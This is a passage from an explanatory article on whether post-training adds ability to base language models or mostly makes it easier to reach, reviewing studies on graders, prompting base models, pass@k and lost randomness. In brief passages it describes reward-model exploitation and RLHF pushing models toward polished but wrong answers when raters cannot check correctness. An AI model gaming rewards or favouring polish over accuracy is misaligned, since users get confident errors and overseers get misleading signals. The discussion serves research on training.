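OpenAI concluded that post-training doesn't substantially alter the base model's capability. That seems right for multiple-choice exams, although the same training made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated. The exam prompts contained solved problems with explanations, which gave the base model most of what it needed to behave like an exam candidate, so the comparison tested ability and left out any gain from tuning making that ability easier to use. Such a gain would have shown up on the free-response questions, but OpenAI said it could not compare the two models fairly there, because its way of sampling answers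 probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

### Right answers that a grader can't read

Most graders are short programs that look for an answer in a fixed place, such as after the words "the answer is". A correct answer anywhere else counts as wrong. Suppose a base model solves 80% of problems but puts only 60% of its answers in the expected place. If the two are independent, it scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. If the tuned model solves 78% of problems and puts 98% of its answers in the expected place, it scores about 76%, a rise of 28 points, although it solves slightly fewer problems.

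Solving a problem and giving a readable answer may not be independent. If the base model solves 80% of problems and gives readable answers to 60%, its score could be as high as 60% if it rambles mainly on problems it can't solve, or as low as 40% if it rambles mainly on problems it has solved. Dropping the unreadable answers won't reliably recover the 80%, because accuracy on the rest could be anything from 67% to 100%. Testers have to read the failures themselves or use a grader more flexible than a fixed rule.

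Likelihood scoring avoids the problem by listing the possible answers and measuring the probability the model gives to each as the next piece of text. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question of whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. If the model gives 1% to the letter for "yes" and 3% to the letter for "no", the paper rescales the two to 25% and 75%. The other 96% of the probability was on something other than an answer, so a user would almost never have got one, but the rescaled score doesn't reflect that. Likelihood scoring is therefore a fair way to compare what two models know, but it hides most of an access gain. It also suits only questions with a short list of options, and it gives the model no room to work through a problem first.

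The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the grader. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues used automatic judges to count answers that were both true and informative. With a few sample questions and answers in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 69% and GPT-3 25%. When they added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT fell to 32% and GPT-3 barely changed, at 24%. Much of InstructGPT's drop came from true but uninformative replies like the one in the instruction.

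Chat templates cause similar trouble. A tuned model is trained with special markers around the user's turn, which may not appear in a base model's training data. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues cut a Qwen model's score from 38% to zero by using another developer's template. Giving each model the format that suits it is fairer than giving both the same one, but then the prompts differ as well as the weights.

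### Base models ahead by thirty points

These effects matter for a recent result that appears to turn the usual ranking upside down. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their tuned versions. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, they obtained these scores:

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
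|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

With no examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B outscored the tuned version by 32.67 points. When the prompt included eight examples, the base version scored higher for four models and the tuned version for four, and no base model led by more than 3.86 points. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely more on particular prompting patterns than on reasoning.

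One comparison in the table counts against that reading. Without examples, the tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 17 points higher than the tuned Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. It is implausible that the smaller model is better at arithmetic, so something about the test must have held the larger tuned models back. Several features of the set-up could explain this.

A problem counted as solved if any of 20 answers was right. For the base models, the researchers started each answer with a different first token to vary the attempts. For the tuned models, they sampled at a temperature of 0.05, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The base models thus had 20 chances, while the tuned models had little more than one. This could make a large difference, because a model that is right on only 20% of independent attempts will get at least one of 20 right 99% of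 the time.

The researchers also extracted answers differently for the base and tuned models. For the base models, a small language model extracted the first final answer from each output, in any format. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, and a program repaired missing or extra braces. A model may reason less well when it has to write its working inside a quoted field, or it may put the answer in the wrong place. Eight solved examples could fix either problem, which would explain why they raised Kimi K2's score by 28 points.

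Munjal and colleagues say that they left testing tuned models with the same sampling to future work, and that they can't tell which part of the tuning caused the differences. Their GSM8K result shows that large base models solve nearly all of these problems when they are given varied attempts and their answers are read leniently, but it is poor evidence that tuning damages reasoning.

The base models' lead was more durable on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. They were ahead in six of the eight pairs with no examples and in seven with one example, by up to 19 points, but the sampling was again unequal. The table also appears to contain a copying error, since the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, which come from different developers, have identical scores in six of the seven categories. Prompt wording again had a large effect. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised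 the tuned Kimi K2's score from 38% to 70%.

The study graded the same MATH-500 answers with two programs. One scored the base version of Qwen3 8B 12.4 points above the tuned version, and the other scored the two level. A manual check found that one grader had rejected a correct fraction because of the command used to typeset it, and that both had rejected a bare "C" where the answer key had the letter in brackets. On a harder, altered set of problems, the tuned Qwen3 14B scored 40% with one grader and 68% with the other. Since the choice of grader can change a score by 28 points, a ten-point gap between a base model and its tuned version is weak evidence that either is better.

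The only clear win for tuning was Llama 3 3B on MATH-500, where the score rose from 29% to 67% with one grader and from 34% to 64% with the other. That gain is too large to be explained by the choice of grader, and the tuned model achieved it with the less favourable sampling. Small models may therefore gain more than large ones from tuning on such problems, at least when their developers include mathematics in the training.

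Plečko and colleagues reached a different result with a method that doesn't require reading the models' answers. They compared five base models with their tuned versions on 94 tasks about the US population, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age and income. A score of 0 means no better than a simple baseline, and 100 means indistinguishable from the survey data. Every tuned model scored at least as well as its base model, including Llama 3 70B, which had shown the widest gap in favour of the base version on GSM8K.

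This result modestly favors tuning. All the models did badly, and the researchers describe the effect as not substantial, with scores improving on some tasks and falling on a few. The test also requires statistical knowledge but no working. The two studies give little reason to think that tuning adds or removes much knowledge in large models. Their results differ mostly in how well each model could give an answer under its test conditions.

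### Scores stage by stage

Chang and colleagues published scores for Amazon's Rufus-Air before and after each round of reinforcement learning, so the effect of RLHF can be read apart from that of the other stages. The table shows one or more benchmarks for each stage:

| Stage | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
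| Instruction following | IFBench (checkable instructions) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | IFBench | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| RLHF | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| RLHF | AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

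The gains on tasks with right answers came before the RLHF stage. The reasoning and coding stages used verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the instruction-following stage used a language model to grade responses against a rubric. RLHF raised the win rates on open-ended prompts but left these three scores about the same. It changed the IFBench score by less than the difference between two evaluations of the finished Rufus-Air, which scored 80.7 in one and 76.9 in the other. An AIME paper has only 30 problems, so a one-point change is less than one problem.

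The developers intended the recipe to work this way. They put RLHF last because a reward model is easier to exploit than a test with a definite result, and they used it for qualities that no such test covers. They were also partly responsible for the absence of an alignment tax. When they trained on an unfiltered set of prompts from Anthropic's 2022 feedback data, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse. A second, more varied set of prompts made scientific reasoning and instruction following worse, apparently because the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably. They released a model trained on a filtered version of Anthropic's prompts. The tax that OpenAI found in 2022 can therefore still appear, and developers avoid it by testing for it and discarding the runs where it occurs.

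Preference tuning can improve instruction following, which is one kind of checkable task. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, credits its DPO stage with better instruction following in both English and Arabic, and with a higher win rate in open-ended comparisons. The 200,000 preference pairs used for Jais 2 included instruction-following examples. Chang and colleagues kept such prompts out of their RLHF stage because their reward model could not judge complex constraints. Whether preference tuning improves instruction following thus depends on the preference data and on whether the reward model can recognize a correct answer.

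Two other developers had post-trained the same base model as Rufus-Air, so Chang and colleagues also compared recipes by running all three assistants through the same tests. On IFBench, the other two scored 33.6 and 29.3, and Rufus-Air scored 76.9. On a customer-service test set in a telecoms company, the other two scored 32.7 and 40.8, and Rufus-Air scored 93.0. On GPQA, all three scored between 72.4 and 75.6. The choice of recipe made a large difference to following instructions and using tools, but very little to answering science questions. One explanation is that the base model already had the scientific knowledge and any competent recipe brings it out. The published tables can't confirm this because they give no score for the base model.

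## How much a well-prompted base model can match

If tuning mostly brings out what a base model learned in pretraining, a good enough prompt should bring out much of it too. The mathematics of RLHF gives one reason to expect this, and researchers have tested it by prompting base models to act as assistants and comparing them with their tuned versions.

### The best possible result of RLHF

Let π₀ be the model that RLHF starts from. Leaving aside any extra updates on pretraining text, training tries to maximize the average reward r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. The best possible model for this objective is

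$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short argument that π\* maximizes the objective. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

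The optimum therefore contains only answers that the starting model could already give. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates it without training the language model further, by sampling 8,192 answers to each prompt from the starting model and reweighting them.

Suppose a starting model gives four kinds of answer to a question, and the reward is 1 for being correct plus 2 for being polished. With β = 1:

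| Answer | Before | Reward | Multiplied by | After | After, if raters can't see correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 30% | 1 | 2.7 | 24% | 13% |
| Wrong, plain | 50% | 0 | 1 | 15% | 22% |
| Correct, polished | 5% | 3 | 20.1 | 29% | 16% |
| Wrong, polished | 15% | 2 | 7.4 | 32% | 49% |

Accuracy rises from 35% to 53%, and the share of polished answers rises from 20% to 62%. The model gives correct and polished answers more often because raters rewarded both. It has learned no new facts, so the rise in accuracy is an access gain.

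When raters reward polish but can't tell which answers are correct, accuracy falls to 29% (last column). Only 25% of the starting model's polished answers were correct, compared with 37.5% of its plain ones, so rewarding polish makes mistakes more common. A weaker penalty (β = 0.5) makes both effects larger, with accuracy reaching 72% if raters can tell which answers are correct and falling to 26% if they can't.

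### What the formula leaves open

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so how likely it is to give an answer matters more than whether it can give it at all.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first. With β = 1, the trained model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second are therefore the starting odds multiplied by the labeller's preference odds. If a good answer starts out a million times rarer than a bad one, labellers would have to prefer it by a million to one to make the two equally likely. With β = 0.1, the preference odds are raised to the tenth power, so an 80% preference, or odds of four to one, is enough (4¹⁰ is just over a million). In theory, RLHF could turn an answer too rare for anyone to have seen into the usual one, and users would reasonably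 call that a new ability.

In practice, training would probably never find that answer, because PPO learns from answers the model samples, and a one-in-a-million answer is rarely sampled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as only approximately optimizing this objective. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind of request can change the answers to another.

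Repeated rounds of RLHF loosen the limit further. If the model from one round becomes the starting point for the next, the rewards add up, so ten rounds with the same reward have the same optimum as one round with a tenth of the penalty. When developers collect new comparisons between rounds, as Anthropic did, the reward model also learns to score kinds of answer that the first model rarely produced.

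Finally, π₀ is usually the SFT model, and the formula puts no limit on what SFT may have added to the base model.

### Prompts in place of tuning

Anthropic tried prompting before it tried RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much polishing. The prompt made models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses. It made small models worse at other tasks, but large models performed about as well with it as without it.

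The researchers expected prompting to have significant limits. They worried that it might only get a model to imitate a blend of its training text. For example, a prompted model might imply that it could book a flight, because the people whose writing it imitates could.

Two years later, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The resulting model, LIMA, followed instructions well. The researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. LIMA is indirect evidence for this hypothesis, because 1,000 examples seem too few to teach much knowledge, but fine-tuning on them still changed the model's weights.

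Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models one token at a time. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, a model tuned with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave its base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens it ranked lower concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, it ranked the key word "Chihuahua" first. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as the answer continued.

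This is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but it overstates how much the base model behaves like an assistant. At every position, the base model was continuing the tuned model's own words, which acted as a prompt. The figures don't show whether it would have started the answer the same way or recovered after going wrong. The remaining 7.8% of tokens can also matter a lot. In a 250-token answer, that is about 20 tokens, and a single "not" among them could reverse a claim.

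Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt that supplied such a start. URIAL, as they called it, contains some general rules and three sample questions with answers. The answers open warmly, list their points under numbers and close with a summary. The whole prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and stays the same for every request. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and depth, and ChatGPT graded safety. The average scores were:

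| Base model | With a bare template | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

Nearly all of the tuned Llama-2-7B's lead came from safety. On the other five qualities it averaged 4.36 and the prompted base model 4.34.

Much of URIAL's gain came from the style of its example answers. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B examples with plain answers instead, it averaged only 3.18. They noticed that people often disliked plain answers even when they contained no factual errors. URIAL therefore reproduces some of the presentation gain from tuning as well as the access gain, and the scores don't separate the two.

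### Stronger opponents and harder requests

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested the same prompt on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave them access to. They used MT-Bench, a set of questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Six of the nine comparisons were:

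| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Of the nine prompted models, only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1 won the first turn, and Lin and colleagues had used both in the original study. None of the nine won the second turn or had the higher average.

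The two Mistral rows suggest that the result depends heavily on the tuned model used for comparison. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2, the tuned model's first-turn score rose by 0.75, while the prompted base model's fell by 0.50. The prompted base model scored slightly higher than the tuned model in version 0.1 but clearly lower in version 0.2, mostly because Mistral released a better tuned model.

Some of the second-turn gap arises because the prompt contains no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added examples with follow-up questions, the second-turn score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. For Mistral-7B v0.2, it rose from 5.55 to as much as 6.31, compared with 7.21 for the tuned version. Better examples closed roughly half the gap. Adding more examples did not close the rest, and first-turn scores levelled off after 10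 to 30 examples.

With up to about 50 examples, fine-tuning Mistral-7B v0.2 on them gave almost the same first-turn scores as putting them in its prompt. With more examples, only the fine-tuned model kept improving. It also got better at second turns, though its training examples had only one turn. The fine-tuning was SFT without RLHF, so some of the improvement that prompting can't match doesn't require human preferences.

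The gap was widest on hard tasks. With URIAL, the base Llama-3-70B scored 4.35 on coding and 3.80 on mathematics, while its tuned version scored 7.85 and 7.35. On writing, the base model scored 8.10 and the tuned version 9.80. Lin and colleagues had already warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning. A longer prompt doesn't always close the gap on simpler tasks either. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit online promotions, tuned Llama and Mistral models clearly beat their base versions even with 32 examples in the prompt.

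Sampling settings mattered almost as much as the prompt. Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns without any examples when it always chose the most probable token and had a repetition penalty, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At more random settings, the unprompted base model did much worse, while the tuned model barely changed. The tuned model's ability to work well at any reasonable setting is a useful access gain that a test using only the best setting won't measure.

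### A prompted model that beat its tuned version

The clearest win for prompting since URIAL comes from Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*. They measured how much each of many candidate examples improved a base model's scores, then had GPT-4o rewrite the best ones to be longer, friendlier and more structured. They combined these into three prompts and tested each on Mistral-7B v0.1. The benchmarks were Lin and colleagues' test set, another set of instructions called Alpaca-eval, and MT-Bench:

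| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Lin and colleagues' test | Alpaca-eval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, factual examples | 4.55 | 4.56 | 6.74 |
| Base, mixed examples in one style | 4.55 | 4.52 | 6.43 |
| Base, mixed examples with a refusal | 4.60 | 4.47 | 6.52 |
| Tuned version | 4.03 | 4.09 | 6.59 |

All three prompts beat the tuned version on the first two tests, but only one did on MT-Bench, which has harder questions. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that this tuned model may not have had dedicated alignment training. It is the same Mistral model that did poorly against URIAL, and Lin and colleagues list it as tuned with SFT only, so beating it is not evidence about RLHF.

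The judge was a language model, and the researchers had chosen and rewritten their examples to raise the scores a language model gave. The content of the answers probably improved as well. On a small set of MT-Bench questions with definite answers, Mistral's accuracy was 42.5% with their factual prompt, compared with 32.5% with URIAL. The researchers don't report the tuned model's accuracy on those questions.

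Llama-2-70B-chat is the only RLHF model here that a prompted base model beat on an overall score. It scored 0.07 lower than the prompted base model on Lin and colleagues' test, but 0.09 higher on MT-Bench. A good prompt could come close to full tuning for that generation of models, on mostly single questions. Prompted base models fell well short of later tuned models, and the short few-shot prefix that OpenAI had given GPT-3 also fell well short of tuning.

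### Measuring how superficial tuning is

Part of the argument over the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from its vague wording. Critics, including Lambert, took it to mean that a few examples should be enough to reach a model's best performance, and found that on many tasks they are not. Supporters were defending the weaker claim that a few examples can improve a model a lot.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable by using the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score. The program can contain a compressed prompt, training examples or small changes to the weights, but the model itself doesn't count towards the program's length. If a short program is enough, the model must already contain most of what the task requires.

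Some very short programs made a large difference. The base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. These base models had not gone through midtraining, so the result doesn't depend on instruction data added at that stage.

Reaching a model's best score took far more bits. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that can be checked automatically. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. By this measure, post-training mostly made good performance easy to reach.

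Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach by any method. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. That could be a gain in ability, but the post-training data included training problems for both tests, and nobody can prove that a given program is the shortest. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. A 545-byte program can take a lot of searching, which people who use a tuned model don't have to do.

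### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Prompting is one way to look for hidden ability, and sampling many answers is another. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, give the standard way to estimate it. If a model answers a problem N times and c of the answers are correct, then

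$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the N are all wrong. Researchers then average the result over all the problems.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 and lower its pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 5%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from about 98% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to somebody who wants one answer, even though it solves fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each.

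Yue and colleagues reported this pattern for RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that RLVR often raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large k about the same, or lowered it. The newer paper attributes this to the lack of reward when every sampled answer is wrong, which keeps a model trained with ordinary RLVR from learning from the problems that would need a new ability.

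*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests the same idea on individual problems. The study collected 29 GSM8K problems for which a small Qwen model's most probable answer was wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model had a 23.5% chance of solving them in one random attempt, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The two-token cue that made an Olmo base model perform as well as its RLVR-trained version also supports this idea.

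In another experiment in that study, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% by a lenient measure of correctness. The paper calls this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning rather than formatting. But a higher score on single answers could still be an access gain, and only repeated sampling from the base model would show whether it is.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found evidence that RLVR does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and applied RLVR at various points during pretraining. On GSM8K, RLVR applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had SFT first, RLVR still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RLVR could only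 refine them. Much of the reported narrowing may therefore depend on the usual practice of doing SFT before RLVR.

Their result doesn't fully contradict Yue and colleagues'. RLVR might improve results at 32 attempts but not at 1,000, where the base model has many more chances to catch up. The experiments used small models and tested only mathematics, and on harder problems RLVR worked less well unless pretraining had included more mathematics. Testing with many attempts also has a weakness, because a grader that checks only final answers will accept lucky guesses.

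Current evidence suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, though under some conditions it can also extend the range of problems the model can solve. SFT can extend that range more directly. In the same experiments, SFT on about 23 correct solutions per problem gave better pass@32 than RLVR did.

### What carries over to RLHF

Nearly all of this evidence is about RLVR, and most of it is about mathematics. But RLHF also learns from the model's own samples, and it usually keeps a KL penalty. Both are reasons to doubt that its reinforcement learning adds much ability.

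In RLHF, though, a reward model can score one answer above another even when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. Training then continues to push the model towards whatever raters like about the higher-scoring wrong answers. Pass@k also requires a way to check each answer, which nobody has for stories or emails, so there is no comparable result for most of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

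Preference tuning and RLVR may also change a model's internal states differently. Li and colleagues measured how many dimensions these states spread across. DPO, which learns from preferences as RLHF does, increased the spread, as did SFT, while RLVR reduced it. Findings about RLVR may therefore not hold for preference tuning.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also hold information that it fails to use in its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for such cases in six base models and their post-trained versions. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a judgment from a model's internal states, then compared the probes' results with the model's answers.

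For statements containing "not", the probes told true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. This is an access gain, because the models held the information internally before tuning and their answers began to reflect it afterwards.

Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again did well, but the models' answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Tuning can therefore make some of a model's knowledge harder to elicit, and comparing a tuned model with its base on one task doesn't show how tuning affected another.

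A successful probe doesn't prove that a prompt could have got the right answer out of the base model, because the probe learns from labelled examples what to look for. Laubrock considers his results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis in how the text is represented, though the changes were not confined to the last layers of the network. In two models whose developers had released checkpoints from each training stage, he found that the change in authorship judgments happened during SFT, before any preference tuning.

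## Tasks that need varied outputs or accurate probabilities

A model that always answers 7 when asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 has failed at the task, but a tester will notice only by asking many times, because 7 is a fine answer on its own. Testers who use answer keys or votes between two outputs judge individual outputs, so they miss faults in how a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs.

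One reason to expect such faults after tuning is that RLHF shifts probability towards whichever continuation scores higher. If a sentence continues one way in 70% of the training text and another way in 30%, a base model gets its lowest loss by giving those continuations probabilities of 70% and 30%. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.02), a reward advantage of only 0.1 for the more common continuation would raise its probability from 70% to 99.7%.

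### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three were the successive stages of Tülu 3: SFT, then DPO, then a final round of reinforcement learning. The fourth was Llama-Instruct, which Meta tuned with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (training on the best of several sampled answers). None of the four used reinforcement learning against a reward model, which was InstructGPT's third step, so the results are about preference tuning more broadly.

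The researchers collected 1,500 random numbers from each model. The base models slightly favoured 7, while the tuned models favoured it heavily, and Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. The tuned models' chi-squared values, which measure distance from equal frequencies, were roughly ten times those of the base models or more.

Unpredictability matters more in games. In rock-paper-scissors, and in a version of hide-and-seek where the model picks a hiding place each round, the models faced an opponent that could read their probabilities and countered their likeliest move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter models:

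| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, final | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, SFT caused a 45-point drop and DPO a further 36-point drop, so preference tuning accounts for a large part, but not all, of the decline. The final stage made little difference. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not show consistently.

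West and Potts raised the sampling temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, until the tuned 8-billion-parameter models' next token was at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed, because the extra randomness pushed probability towards outputs that weren't valid answers.

Asking for ten numbers in one reply worked better. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu models came closer to equal frequencies than the base model did, with chi-squared values between 18 and 23 against 29. They did this partly by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of ten usually contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base model but zero for every tuned model. So a different prompt can make the frequencies more equal without making the draws independent.

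Someone who needs a random number can have the model call a program that generates one. The loss matters more to people who want an AI agent to bargain for them, since the other side could learn to exploit a predictable agent. Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities, though, so the scores in the table are close to a worst case.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts also compared poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the final Tülu 3. Each model wrote five four-line poems each about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Raters judged pairs of poems on originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks.

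The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, and a tuned model wrote the most pleasant one on all four. Raters' favourite poem came from a tuned model on three topics and from the base model on one. If all three models had been equally likely to write the most original poem, the base model would have had a 1 in 81 chance of doing so on all four topics, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, very short poems on only four topics are weak evidence for claims about creative writing.

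Across the contests, preference rose with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). Training on preferences would therefore tend to make poems more pleasant but not more original.

The poems printed with the study also show a loss of variety, which comparing single poems would not measure. Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its poems about sleep begin with "Softly". A writer looking for ideas therefore gains little by asking again, though a reader who wants one agreeable poem loses nothing. The prompt only asked for a poem on the topic, so asking for something unusual might have narrowed the gap.

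### Predicting what people do

Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for voters, customers or participants in experiments. The model then has to estimate how likely people are to do something, even when raters would not approve of it.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. People bargained over money, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated a price, or played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each model received the rules and the history so far. The researchers measured how well the probabilities it gave to the possible decisions correlated with what people chose.

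The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. Prompt format explains only part of this gap. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both models got the same plain prompt, and 5.3 to 1 when both got the tuned model's chat template. Across ten prompt wordings tested on bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. One of those wordings was an explicit request to predict what a human would do, and it didn't help the tuned models either.

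The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because results from related models are not independent and 97 of the 235 comparisons used Alibaba's Qwen models. But base models also won most comparisons in each of the other large families, including all 17 with Llama. Their advantage varied a lot by game. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median difference in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.11 in the repeated matrix games.

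The result reversed on simpler decisions. Tuned models won 57 to 14 on games played only once and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. In the longer bargaining games, tuned models also led 61 to 32 in the first round, before there was any history, but base models led 82 to 4 from the second round on.

This pattern counts against the idea that tuning simply damaged the models. Shapira and colleagues think that tuned models lean towards predicting how people are supposed to behave. In one-off games, people's choices roughly follow game theory, and the tuned models' predictions were closer to game theory than the base models' were. Over repeated rounds, however, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges. The researchers also offer a more mundane explanation, that textbooks cover one-off games and tuning may have reinforced the textbook answers. They compared only finished models, so their results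 don't show which training stage is responsible.

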